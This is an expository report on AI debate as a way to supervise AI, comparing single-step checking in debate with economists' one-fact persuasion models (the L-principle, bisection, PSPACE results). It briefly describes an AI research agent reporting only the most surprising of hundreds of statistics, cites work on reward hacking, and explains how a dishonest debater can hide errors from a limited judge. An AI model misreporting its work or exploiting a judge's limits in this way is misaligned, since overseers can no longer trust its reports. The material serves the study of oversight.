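# Single-step checking in AI debate compared with one-fact persuasion models

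## Two judges who can check only one thing

AI debate is a proposed method of supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for a person to check. Two AI systems with opposed aims argue about whether an answer is correct. A judge, usually a human but sometimes a weaker AI model, decides between them after looking closely at only a small part of what they said. Economists had already studied a problem that looks much the same. In their models of persuasion, someone makes a request, such as for a job or a client's release from custody, and cites facts to support it. The person deciding whether to grant the request has time to verify only one fact. Both fields have theorems about how well such a limited judge can do.

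The economic work goes back to Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*. In the 2000 draft of that paper, a judge has to choose whichever of two outcomes the majority of five facts supports. Two debaters know all five facts and cannot lie about them, but the rules leave time to reveal only two. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, studied a single speaker who may lie and a judge who can check one fact. Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues (2026), in *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion*, extend later models from the same series and list the supervision of AI systems among the applications. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed AI debate in *AI safety via debate* and took their theory from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require.

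This section uses "judge" for what economists usually call a "listener" or "receiver" and debate theorists call a "judge" or "verifier". A speaker is a party who wants the judge to accept a claim whether or not it is justified. The debaters, Alice and Bob, have opposed aims and argue before the judge. Alice makes the claim and Bob disputes it.

### Receipts and running totals

Suppose Alice, the treasurer of a club, claims that it spent no more than $100,000 last year, in 1,000 payments. The judge must accept or reject the claim and has time to look at only one item.

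In one version of the story, the only record is Alice's drawer of 1,000 receipts. She can recite the amounts, truthfully or not, and the judge can pull out one receipt and read it. If the club really spent $100,300, Alice can bring the total under the limit by reciting a $520 receipt as $20. Her other 999 amounts are true, and the judge can't work out from them which one is false.

In the other version, the payments p₁, …, p₁₀₀₀ are in a public ledger that nobody disputes. Alice presents 1,000 running totals. She starts from s₀ = 0, each later total should equal sₖ = sₖ₋₁ + pₖ, and she claims that s₁₀₀₀ is at most $100,000. To check a line, the judge reads the previous total, the payment and the new total, and does one addition. Suppose Alice again hides $500, by writing a total at line 400 that is $500 too low, and adds correctly from there on. All 601 totals from line 400 to line 1,000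 are now false, but only line 400 is a *faulty step*, a step that does not follow from the earlier lines it relies on. The total at line 700 is false, but it follows correctly from the false total before it, so a judge who checks only line 700 will find nothing wrong. Anyone with the ledger and enough time could find the error at line 400 by redoing the sums.

The receipts are *held facts*. A held fact is a piece of evidence whose value exists before the argument begins. Anyone with access to it knows its value, and nobody can derive it from public information. The running totals are *computed steps*. A computed step is a line of an argument that follows by a known rule from earlier lines or public input, so anyone can work it out with enough effort. The *transcript* is the written list of all the steps.

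Each field has a formal version of one of these definitions. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) describe the speaker by a list of "aspects" x = (x₁, …, xₙ), called the speaker's type. The speaker knows x, while the judge knows only the probability pₓ of each possible list. They assume for simplicity that every combination has a positive probability, so reading one aspect may shift the odds on another but never rules out any of its values. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, start from a machine that runs for T steps on an input that everyone can see. The machine writes a string of symbols y₁, …, y_T, called the transcript, and the last symbol is its answer. The relevant coordinates for step t are the transcript entries that the machine reads to write yₜ. In the ledger, total 400 depends on total 399 and on one payment.

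Public information determines the value of a computed step, though finding that value may take a great deal of work, whereas it can leave several possible values for a privately held fact.

### Three hard cases

Real evidence can include both held facts and computed steps. Suppose a laboratory's log of a private experiment reports that a treatment worked in 40 out of 50 trials. The 50 entries are held facts, while the percentage and any statistical test are computed steps for anyone who has the log. If the laboratory publishes the log, the entries become public input, but whether they match what happened in the room remains a held fact. Irving and colleagues illustrate this limit with the example of a coin toss, where two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether the coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the result.

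*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the same boundary. An AI agent carrying out a research project in quantitative social science might calculate hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and report only the most surprising. If the data are public, anyone can recompute the reported statistic. But the number of others the agent tried first is a held fact, which only a record of its work could establish.

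A citation to a published paper mixes the two kinds. What the paper says is public input for a judge with a library, but a judge without one has about as little access to it as to a receipt in Alice's drawer. Whether the cited result is *correct* is a separate question. A theorem rests on a chain of computed steps that somebody has already written out, whereas a survey finding rests on answers that the researchers collected and may not have released. Li and colleagues treat "this paper is correct and supports the claim" as a sub-claim that the debaters can break down and argue about in turn. That seems right for the theorem, but for the survey it works only to the extent that the debaters can access the data.

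*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training in which an AI model supplies the reward, sets a strict rule for citations in its mathematics debates, where nobody has a search tool. Alice may use standard undergraduate facts without proof, but the judge must mark her solution incorrect if it relies on an advanced outside result that she does not prove in full. The judge is also told that Alice might cite results that do not exist. Apart from the undergraduate facts, only computed steps are admissible as evidence.

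The hardest case to classify is a prediction of what a human rater would say. No known rule derives the rater's answer from public input, so it is not a computed step. Debate theorists represent human judgement by an *oracle*, a source of answers that one can query but not inspect. For Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the oracle is a function that answers yes or no to every question of a certain length. The debaters use their training to predict how a person would answer, while the judge asks an actual person, which is the expensive part. If the function is deterministic, the rater's answer exists in advance and counts as a held fact, but an unusual one, because it is held on the judge's side and both debaters can guess at it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider a version in which each query receives an independent random answer, so that only a probability is settled in advance.

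Their oracle also covers search results and readings from cameras or sensors. Debate theory can therefore include facts from outside the computation, as long as both debaters and the judge can ask for them. Alice's drawer doesn't meet this condition because Bob has no key.

### What each judge lacks

The economists' judge is an excellent reasoner who lacks only data. This judge knows the probability of every type and which types deserve acceptance, can predict how a self-interested speaker will respond to any rule, and can work out the best rule in advance. With all 1,000 receipts, the judge could decide every case correctly.

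The judge in debate theory may have all the data from the start but lack the computation needed to answer the question. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers below 2ⁿ. Their judge can test any single number quickly but cannot go through all 2ⁿ of them, and more documents would not help.

The division also appears within research on AI debate. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyses a model whose judge is much closer to the economists'. The model describes the world by a long list of elementary features, all of which both debaters can see. The judge starts with correct probabilities, updates them as the debaters reveal features, and can verify one feature per debate. The judge's only reasoning error is to treat the revealed features as if nobody had chosen them for effect. Its other limits are that it lacks data and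 has the patience to hear only a limited number of features.

Experimenters have had a practical reason to make the same substitution. In 2018 AI systems were mostly weaker than people, so Irving and colleagues could not easily set up debaters who outthought their judge. Instead, they gave the debaters information that the judge could not see, and they described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". In one of their games, two people look at a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who cannot see it. Each debater may reveal one pixel, which is a held fact.

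Later experiments separate the two conditions. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) has "extractive" tasks, in which only the debaters can read an article, and "closed" tasks, which have no article and in which the debaters are simply more skilled than the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the judge see both the problem and the proposed answer. They point out that debate lost some of its advantage in earlier hidden-passage experiments once the judge could read the passage, which suggests that part of the gain came from fetching evidence. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also give the debaters no privileged access to the truth and rely on debaters who are more capable than the judges. Results from hidden-article experiments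 are evidence about the economists' judge, but applying them to a judge who can see everything and understand little of it requires a further argument.

### Rules, mistakes and guarantees

An *acceptance rule* states what the judge checks after each message and when the judge accepts. Glazer and Rubinstein call it a mechanism and write it as a set of messages and a function that assigns each message a lottery ⟨π₀, d₀; π₁, d₁; …; πₙ, dₙ⟩. With probability πₖ the judge checks aspect k, and dₖ gives the decision for each value the judge might find there. With probability π₀ the judge checks nothing and takes the decision d₀. The speaker sees the rule before choosing a message. *Commitment* means that the judge must follow the rule even if departing from it would later look better.

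Let A be the set of types whose request is justified and R the set of all others, and let q(x) be the highest chance of acceptance that a speaker of type x can get with any message. The judge errs with probability μₓ = 1 − q(x) if x is in A and μₓ = q(x) if x is in R. The *mistake probability* of the rule is the average of μₓ over all types, Σ pₓμₓ.

Under a natural rule for the drawer, Alice recites all 1,000 amounts, and the judge rejects if they add up to more than the limit. Otherwise the judge draws one receipt at random and accepts if it matches what she said. A treasurer who kept within the limit always passes. One who overspent, and who can hide the excess by misstating a single receipt, passes 999 times in 1,000. If the judge thought beforehand that one treasurer in ten had overspent in this way, the mistake probability is 0.0999, compared with 0.1 for accepting everybody without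 opening the drawer.

Debate theorists instead state their guarantees as *completeness* and *soundness*. Completeness means that an honest party with a true claim wins, and soundness means that a false claim loses, either always or with a stated probability. In the definition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, an honest Alice with a true claim must win with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. If the claim is false, an honest Bob must keep the probability that it is accepted to s or less, whatever Alice does. The definition requires c to be above one half and s to be below it. The rule for the drawer is perfectly complete but fails the soundness requirement, because s would have to be 0.999.

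This definition uses no prior probabilities. It has to hold for every claim, while a mistake probability is an average and can be small even if the judge always errs on some rare type. The definition also requires the honest debater to win within a set computing time, even against an opponent whose time is unlimited. Glazer and Rubinstein's economic model needs no such limit because the speaker already knows x.

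Theorists describe which questions debate can settle using three classes of yes-or-no questions. P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a reasonably short proof that such an algorithm can check. PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a similarly limited amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge limited to P can settle questions in NP by checking one party's proof. Irving and colleagues show that the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE by listening to two debaters who play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. The ledger question is an easy one in P because Bob needs only 1,000 additions to find the faulty line.

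Bob is much worse off with the drawer, because a debate guarantee depends on him finding an error and pointing to it, and he cannot point to a false receipt he has never seen. The economists' results also assume a speaker who knows the truth without effort, but in a long argument both debaters may lack that knowledge. In what is called an obfuscated argument, both sides know there is an error but neither can feasibly locate it. It is therefore an open question which guarantees still hold when totals replace receipts or the reverse, and each theorem has to be checked separately.

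## One checked fact: how well a judge can do against a single speaker

A random check of Alice's drawer catches an overspending treasurer once in 1,000 attempts. The judge might do better by letting Alice pick the receipt, setting a stricter standard for some receipts than for others, or sometimes turning her down without looking. Glazer and Rubinstein worked out the limits of all such rules for a speaker with two facts, and their analysis depends on one inequality about three types of speaker.

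With two facts, the speaker's type is a pair (i, j), where i and j are the values of the first and second facts. As before, A is the set of types whose request is justified and R is the set of all others. In one of the paper's examples, an employer wants to hire a worker only if the worker's average performance in two earlier jobs was high enough, but has time to interview only one of the former bosses.

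The speaker loses nothing by lying here. An unqualified worker caught lying doesn't get the job, but wouldn't have gotten it by telling the truth either. The employer should therefore expect every applicant to claim to be qualified, and can learn from the claim only by using it to decide what to check.

### The L-principle

Suppose the employer wants only workers who did well in both jobs. After phoning the first boss, the employer can't tell these workers from those who did well only in the first job, and likewise for the second boss and the second job. However the employer divides the calls between the two bosses, any call that leads to hiring a worker who did well in both jobs would also have led to hiring one who did well only in the job that boss supervised.

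To state this generally, take a justified type (i, j) and two unjustified types, (i, s) and (t, j), each of which shares one fact with it. On a grid of types the three make the shape of an L, and Glazer and Rubinstein call any such trio an L. The L-principle limits the judge's chances of error, μ, about these three types. Under any acceptance rule,

μᵢⱼ + μᵢₛ + μₜⱼ ≥ 1.

For the proof, let m be the message that maximizes the probability that type (i, j) is accepted. The judge may randomize after hearing m. Let a₀ be the probability that the judge accepts without checking, a₁ the probability that the judge checks the first fact and accepts on finding i, and a₂ the probability that the judge checks the second fact and accepts on finding j. The judge accepts type (i, j) in exactly these three cases, so μᵢⱼ = 1 − a₀ − a₁ − a₂.

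Type (i, s) can also send m. A judge who checks the first fact will find i, just as with the justified type, so the judge accepts (i, s) with probability at least a₀ + a₁. Accepting (i, s) is a mistake, so μᵢₛ ≥ a₀ + a₁. By the same reasoning, μₜⱼ ≥ a₀ + a₂. Adding the three lines gives a total of at least 1 + a₀, which is at least 1.

The inequality holds because every outcome of the judge's draw after m leads to a mistake about at least one speaker. The judge either rejects the justified speaker or accepts on evidence that at least one of the unjustified speakers could also have supplied. The proof doesn't use how common the types are, so the principle holds whatever the judge believed beforehand.

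It also gives a quick way to show that a rule is the best possible. Suppose all types are equally likely and a problem contains five Ls, no two of which share a member. The mistakes must then add up to at least five, so a rule that makes exactly five cannot be improved.

### A threshold of two thirds

Suppose the two facts are numbers x₁ and x₂, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the request is justified if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Half of all requests are then justified. A judge who ignores what the speaker says does best by checking x₁ and accepting if it is at least 1/2, and is wrong a quarter of the time.

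Now let the speaker name the fact to be checked, and let the judge accept if its value is at least some threshold z of 1/2 or more. Two kinds of mistake follow. A speaker with one value above z and a total below 1 gets in without deserving to, and these speakers fill two triangles with a combined area of (1 − z)². A speaker with both values below z and a total of at least 1 fails despite deserving to pass, and these fill a triangle of area (2z − 1)²/2. The mistake probability is

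(1 − z)² + (2z − 1)²/2,

which is smallest at z = 2/3, where it equals 1/9 + 1/18 = 1/6.

At z = 1/2 the formula gives 1/4, no better than ignoring the speaker. The speaker will always show the better fact, and three quarters of all speakers have at least one value of 1/2 or higher, while five ninths have one of 2/3 or higher. The judge therefore has to require more than 1/2, which would be the natural standard for a fact that nobody selected.

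Glazer and Rubinstein use the L-principle to prove that no rule can bring the probability of a mistake below 1/6. The justified speakers with both values at most 2/3 fill a triangle of area 1/18. Each point (x₁, x₂) in it forms an L with (x₁ − 1/3, x₂) and (x₁, x₂ − 1/3), which both have totals of at most 1 and so are unjustified, except on the boundary. By the L-principle, the mistakes over the triangle and its two shifted copies must add up to at least 1/18. A second family of Ls starts from the unjustified speakers with x₁ above 2/3, and matches each (x₁, x₂) with the justified (x₁, x₂ + 1/3) and the unjustified (x₁ − 2/3, x₂ + 1/3). Swapping the two facts gives a third family. The nine triangles don't overlap, so the total probability of a mistake is at least 3/18, or 1/6.

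The result doesn't depend on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. Glazer and Rubinstein show that a pair of thresholds is optimal for any evenly distributed pair of values, as long as higher values always favor acceptance and the set R is closed (it contains its boundary) and convex (it contains every point on the line segment between any two of its members).

### Claims that one fact cannot support

A high value of x₁ makes a high total more likely, but in other problems a single fact carries no information about the answer. Suppose a speaker claims that two laboratories got the same reading, and the judge can phone only one of them. Each reading is a whole number from 1 to 10, all 100 pairs are equally likely, and the claim is true for ten of them. If the judge learns that the first laboratory got a 7, the chance of a match is still one in ten.

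The judge does best by rejecting everyone, which produces ten mistakes, one for each matching pair. The proof uses ten Ls. The first is made up of (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), the second of (2, 2), (3, 2) and (2, 3), and so on up the diagonal to the last, made up of (10, 10), (1, 10) and (10, 1). No two of these Ls share a pair, so every rule makes at least ten mistakes. The same construction works for any number of values above two. With two values it fails because the Ls overlap, and a judge who checks one of the two facts at random errs on only a quarter of the pairs, compared with half for rejecting everyone.

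A judge who rejects everyone has a 10 percent probability of making a mistake, which falls to 1 percent if there are 100 possible readings. These figures are low only because true claims are rare. The judge never accepts a true claim, so the rule has the worst possible completeness.

Glazer and Rubinstein use two simple rules to show that, with two facts, the judge can always keep the probability of a mistake at or below 1/3. Let δ be the probability that the request is justified. The first rule is to reject everyone, which is a mistake with probability δ. The second is to ask for both values, reject any speaker whose claimed values don't justify the request, and otherwise toss a fair coin to choose which value to check, accepting if it matches the claim. Under this rule, honest speakers with justified requests always pass. A speaker with an unjustified request must lie about at least one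 value and so passes at most half the time, which makes the probability of a mistake at most (1 − δ)/2. The smaller of δ and (1 − δ)/2 is largest when δ = 1/3, where both equal 1/3. In the matching problem with three possible readings, even the best rule has a mistake probability of 1/3, so the bound cannot be lowered.

### Calculating the best rule

Counting separate Ls isn't always enough, because in many problems the Ls share members. Glazer and Rubinstein's general method treats the mistake for each type x as an unknown number κₓ, and minimises Σ pₓκₓ subject to κₓ ≥ 0 for every type and κᵢⱼ + κᵢₛ + κₜⱼ ≥ 1 for every L. This is a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the quantity to minimise and the constraints use only weighted sums of the unknowns.

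By the L-principle the mistakes of any rule satisfy these constraints, so no rule can beat the programme's minimum. It remains to find a rule that reaches it, and the solution κ itself supplies the recipe. The judge rejects anyone who claims to be an unjustified type. After a claim to be the justified type (i, j), the judge

- rejects outright with probability κᵢⱼ;
- verifies the first fact with a probability equal to the smallest κᵢₛ among the unjustified types that share i;
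- verifies the second fact with a probability equal to the smallest κₜⱼ among the unjustified types that share j.

Verifying a fact means checking it and accepting if and only if it matches the claim. If no unjustified type shares the value in question, the judge uses 1 in place of the smallest κ. When κᵢⱼ is above zero, the three probabilities add up to exactly 1, since otherwise κᵢⱼ could have been lower. When κᵢⱼ is zero, the other two may add up to more than 1, in which case the judge reduces them until their sum is at most 1.

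An unjustified speaker of type (i, s) who claims to be (i, j) passes only if the judge verifies the first fact, which happens with probability at most κᵢₛ under the recipe. A justified speaker who tells the truth fails with probability κᵢⱼ. The rule's chance of a mistake on each type is therefore at most that type's κ value, and since κ was the minimum, the rule's overall chance of a mistake cannot be any lower.

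The programme's constraints don't cover everything a speaker might do. For example, none of them covers a justified speaker imitating a different justified type. Some sets of numbers therefore satisfy every constraint but correspond to no possible rule. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the best set always corresponds to a possible rule.

A linear programme with a solution always has one at a corner of the region defined by its constraints, and the mathematician Noga Alon proved that at every corner of this region each κₓ is 0, 1/2 or 1. The judge therefore never needs more randomness than one toss of a fair coin. When a speaker claims to be justified, an optimal judge rejects the claim, verifies one particular fact, tosses a coin to choose which fact to verify, or tosses a coin to choose between rejecting and verifying one particular fact. Glazer and Rubinstein had at first conjectured that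 the judge would never need to reject a justified type half the time. Alon's result allowed exceptions, and they found one, a table of 56 types in which every optimal rule rejects some justified type half the time.

Checking at random helps in a problem that reverses the laboratory example. A lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other. Each witness has ten possible stories, and the court can investigate only one witness. The claim is false only for the ten pairs of matching stories. If the court asks the lawyer for both stories and checks one at random, it wrongly accepts the claim half the time for each matching pair, for a total of five mistakes on average. A court that doesn't randomize makes at least nine, because each matching pair it correctly rejects after the first forces it to wrongly reject a pair that does conflict.

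### A thousand facts that must all be good

Alice's drawer holds far more than two facts. The following calculation, which is this report's own, applies the same argument to n facts that must all be good for the request to be justified.

Let μ be the probability that the judge rejects a speaker whose facts are all good and who sends the best message for that type. As before, let a₀ be the probability that the judge accepts after this message without checking, and let aₖ be the probability that the judge checks fact k and accepts on finding it good. Then a₀ + a₁ + … + aₙ = 1 − μ. A speaker whose only bad fact is number k can send the same message, and the bad fact matters only if the judge checks it. This speaker passes with probability at least 1 − μ − aₖ. There are n such speakers, one for each position of the bad fact, and adding up their chances gives at least

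n(1 − μ) − (a₁ + … + aₙ) ≥ (n − 1)(1 − μ).

For n = 2, this is the L-principle again. With 1,000 receipts, if the judge always accepts honest claimants, μ is zero and the 1,000 chances of escape add up to at least 999. So a single bad receipt escapes at least 99.9 percent of the time on average, whatever the judge asks and however they interpret the answers.

Drawing one receipt at random achieves exactly this. If one treasurer in ten has overspent, and the bad receipt is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, no rule has a lower mistake probability than the natural rule's 0.0999. The judge can make a bad receipt less likely to escape by rejecting more claims at random, but would then also reject more honest treasurers. Rejecting half of them lowers the average escape rate only to 49.95 percent.

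The average gives every position equal weight, so a judge who knows which receipts are most often falsified can do better. If 40 percent of dishonest treasurers falsify the largest receipt, a judge who always checks that one will catch 40 percent of them. But a treasurer who knew this rule in advance could falsify one of the other 999 receipts and never be caught. With c checks, the average escape rate is at least 1 − c/n, so catching a single bad receipt half the time takes 500 checks.

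Ball and Gao (2025), in *Checking Cheap Talk*, prove a closely related bound. They study a seller whose product has N attributes, each good or bad, and a buyer who can inspect one of them before deciding whether to buy. The buyer's initial beliefs treat all the attributes alike. In any equilibrium, the probability of selling a product with j − 1 good attributes is at least (j − 1)/j times the probability of selling one with j. Their proof also averages over the ways of spoiling one good attribute. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives a bound for products with more bad attributes. For example, if a drawer of 1,000 good receipts always passes, a drawer of 1,000 with 100 bad ones passes at least 90 percent of the time. Glazer and Rubinstein's judge is bound to a rule for responding and Ball and Gao's buyer is not, but the bound applies to both because it uses only the seller's freedom to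 imitate a better product.

The L-principle alone would have missed most of the problem. For a perfect drawer and any two drawers with one bad receipt each, it requires only that the two escape rates add up to at least 1. An escape rate of 50 percent for every such drawer would satisfy this, but no rule can achieve that for 1,000 receipts without rejecting honest claimants. In *Persuasion and dynamic communication*, Sher (2014) showed that this limit is general. With one check, the L-principle is valid for any number of facts, but the linear programme built on it is guaranteed to give the right answer only when there are two facts.

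Sher's replacement works for any number. For each justified type x and each fact m that x could show, let β(x, m) be the probability that the judge asks for m after the speaker claims to be x. The programme minimises Σ pₓμₓ under two conditions. For each justified type x, the probabilities β(x, m) must add up to 1 − μₓ. For each unjustified type y, and every justified type x that y might imitate, μ_y must be at least the sum of β(x, m) over the facts that both types could show. Sher also proves that if the speaker can present only one piece of evidence, a longer exchange of questions and answers cannot produce fewer mistakes than one claim followed by one request.

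### When a liar has something to lose

These limits hold because an unjustified speaker risks nothing by lying. Suppose instead that a dishonest treasurer gains G if the judge accepts and pays a fine F if the judge finds the bad receipt. If the judge checks one of 1,000 receipts at random, lying stops being worthwhile once F reaches 999 times G, even though the check is no more likely to find the bad receipt than before.

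A graded reward can work without any fine. *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) describes a job candidate with mathematical skill x and coding skill y, who wants the firm's estimate of x + y to be as high as possible. The firm can test only one skill. It asks the candidate for the ratio p = x/(x + y), gives the mathematics test with probability p and the coding test otherwise, and uses the ratio to work out the untested skill from the tested one. A candidate who reports a false ratio gains if one test comes up and loses if the other does. The gain and loss cancel exactly on average, so the candidate has no reason to lie and the firm can learn both skills from a single test.

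With more items, the firm can check each one with a probability proportional to its claimed size, and treat a claimant it catches lying as worth nothing. For example, suppose an employee submits 1,000 receipts that truly total $100,000, but inflates a $20 receipt to $520, bringing the claim to $100,500. The employer checks the inflated receipt with probability 520/100,500, or about half of one percent, and pays nothing if it doesn't match. The employer misses the lie more than 99 percent of the time, but the employee's expected payment is still only $99,980, which is $20 less than an honest claim would have brought. Whatever the employee misstates, the expected payment is the sum of the items left true, so lying never raises it.

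This works because a claimant with a slightly smaller total can get nearly all of the payment by being honest, and would risk losing it by lying. Carroll and Egorov show that the method fails when the facts are worth much more together than separately. If a candidate's value is the *lower* of two skills, someone with scores of 0 and 1 gets nothing by being honest, so they have nothing to lose by claiming 1 and 1. To prevent this lie, the firm must always test the first skill. To prevent the same lie from someone with scores of 1 and 0, it must always test the second, but it can test only one. Requests that are justified only if every fact is good have the same structure, as do long calculations whose results count only if every step is right.

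### Letting the speaker choose the fact

In the models so far, the judge decides what to check after hearing the speaker. In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) gave that choice to the speaker. In the drawer example, Alice now pulls out the receipt herself. A speaker of type x has a set of statements σ(x), each of which proves its own content, and presents exactly one. The judge's rule assigns each statement s a probability f(s) of acceptance.

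In this model, an L has a more general form: a justified type x and a group of unjustified types who, between them, can make every statement that x can make. The mistake probabilities across the L again add up to at least 1, because any statement that gets x accepted would get someone in the group accepted with the same probability.

Randomizing no longer helps the judge. If a rule accepts some statements with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, the judge can remove the lowest such probability without making more mistakes overall. The change depends on the speakers whose best option is a statement accepted with that probability. If most of them, weighted by how likely each is, are justified, the judge can raise the probability to the next level up. Otherwise, the judge can lower it to zero. Repeating this step leaves a rule that always accepts or always rejects each statement.

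The best rule can still look odd. Suppose a speaker must show that at least three out of five experts support a proposal, each expert is equally likely to be for or against, and the speaker has time to present two opinions. A judge who accepts any two supporting opinions makes a mistake in 10 of the 32 possible cases. The judge does better by splitting the experts into a group of three and a group of two, and requiring both opinions to come from the same group. Whenever three experts are in favour, at least two of them share a group, so a speaker whose claim is true can always succeed. A speaker whose claim is false can succeed in only four cases, and Glazer and Rubinstein use the Ls to prove that no rule makes fewer than four mistakes. The judge can divide the experts by gender or anything else, as long as the division is fixed in advance, because it has nothing to do with the proposal's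 merits and serves only to make acceptable pairs of opinions harder to find.

According to Sher, when the speaker rather than the judge chooses which fact to check, the judge loses only the ability to make unpredictable requests. If the speaker can predict which fact the judge will request, the speaker can present it without being asked. The judge therefore does equally well in both models exactly when random requests bring no benefit. The table gives the lowest possible probability of a mistake for four problems in which all types are equally likely.

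| Request is justified if | Judge asks, possibly at random | Speaker chooses |
|---|---|---|
| two numbers between 0 and 1 add up to at least 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| two readings, each from 1 to 10, are equal | 10/100 | 10/100 |
| two readings, each from 1 to 10, are different | 5/100 | 9/100 |
| an even number of three yes-or-no facts are "yes" | 1/3 | 3/8 |

The last row is Sher's example. When the judge can choose which fact to check, a speaker with an unjustified request has to lie about at least one of the three facts, and checking one at random exposes a single lie a third of the time. When the speaker chooses which fact to show, the judge's best rule is to accept anyone who can show a "no", which lets in three of the four unjustified types.

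Sher also gives a condition, called foresight, that guarantees equal results. It requires every justified speaker to have one piece of evidence that is hardest to fake. Any unjustified speaker who could produce that piece could also produce everything else the justified speaker has. An applicant's licence would qualify if every unqualified person who managed to obtain one could also obtain the applicant's other documents. The judge would then always ask for the licence. Foresight isn't necessary for equal results, since the first two problems in the table lack it and the judge still loses nothing.

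The two models differ sharply in how hard it is to find the best rule. When the judge asks, Sher's linear programme finds it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of types and statements. When the speaker chooses, Sher proves that the task is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Even the easier task is infeasible for a drawer of 1,000 good-or-bad receipts if the judge has to list every type, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. The natural rule for the drawer avoids this difficulty only because the receipts are interchangeable and a short argument can replace the programme.

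## One checked step: how debate narrows an argument to a single point

If one of the 1,000 receipts in Alice's drawer is false, a judge who checks one at random will miss it 999 times in 1,000. If the disputed items are instead computed steps that Bob can recompute, he can tell the judge where to look, and one check settles the dispute. Debate theorists have two main procedures for finding the step to check. In bisection, Alice and Bob repeatedly halve the part of the argument they disagree about. In cross-examination, Alice writes out every step and Bob names one that he disputes.

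### Bisection

Irving and colleagues explain bisection with their prime-counting example. Suppose Alice claims there are 19 primes below 64, when there are 18, and the judge has time to test only one number. Alice must therefore say how many of her 19 primes are below 32, which also fixes her count for the numbers from 32 to 63. The true counts are 11 and 7, so at least one of hers must be false. Bob names a half with a false count, Alice splits that count in the same way, and they continue until only one number is left.

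| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count | Half that Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 63 | 19 | 18 | 11 + 8 | 32 to 63 |
| 32 to 63 | 8 | 7 | 4 + 4 | 48 to 63 |
| 48 to 63 | 4 | 3 | 1 + 3 | 56 to 63 |
| 56 to 63 | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 | 60 to 63 |
| 60 to 63 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 62 to 63 |
| 62 to 63 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 | 63 |

After Bob's sixth choice, Alice's claim depends on 63 being prime. The judge works out that 63 is 7 × 9 and rejects the claim.

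Alice could have hidden the extra prime somewhere else. If she had claimed 12 primes below 32 and 7 above, Bob would have picked the lower half. If she had claimed 13 and 6, both counts would have been false and he could have picked either. Two true counts cannot add up to a false total, so Bob always has a false half to choose. If Alice claims 18 and splits it truthfully every time, Bob can only lead the judge to a true statement about a single number, and he loses. If she claims 19 and loses, the judge learns that 19 is wrong but not that 18 is right.

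Each choice halves the range, so a dispute about the primes below 2ⁿ takes n rounds. There are about 10³⁰ numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, yet the judge needs only 100 subtractions and one primality test. The debaters must do far more work, because Bob can reliably pick the false half only if he can work out the true counts. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps, or about 10¹⁵ when n is 100.

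The same procedure works for a long simulation. Alice gives the simulation's state at the halfway point and at the end, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about one step. The simulation must be deterministic, so that the same state always leads to the same next state.

The treasurer's ledger is a simulation of this kind, with the running total as its state. Everyone agrees that the total starts at zero, and Bob disputes Alice's total at line 1,000. He compares her total at line 500 with his own. If hers is false, the first half contains an error; otherwise the second half does. Either way, the part still in dispute begins with a true total and ends with a false one. After at most ten such rounds, that part is a single line where Alice adds a payment to a true total and gets the wrong answer.

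### What debate can settle with unlimited debaters

Prime counting is one case of the theorem that debate can settle any question in PSPACE. To prove it, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm H that takes a question q and whatever the debaters have said about it, runs in polynomial time (the time limit that defines P), and answers yes or no. Without any debaters, the judge computes H(q) and can settle the questions in P. If Alice may offer one statement x in support of "yes", the right answer is "yes" when some x makes H(q, x) accept, which covers the questions in NP. If Bob may then reply with y, Alice needs an x that survives every possible reply:

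∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Each further statement adds another ∃ or ∀. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas of this kind express every question in PSPACE. The theorem follows directly, provided both debaters play perfectly.

Debate with such a judge can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a machine with enough time could play through every possible debate, keeping only the current one in memory, and find out which side can force a win.

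Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go. Whether the first player can force a win depends on an enormous tree of possible games. Two perfect players can settle the question by playing one game, while a novice checks that they follow the rules and counts the score. That game is good evidence about the whole tree because each player chose the strongest move at every turn, so a game between mediocre players would be much weaker evidence.

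The theorem therefore depends heavily on its assumption that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity arguments as analogies only and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. More specifically, Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that if the honest debater's power is unlimited, a protocol may require it to search every possible solution by brute force in order to win, which no real AI system could do.

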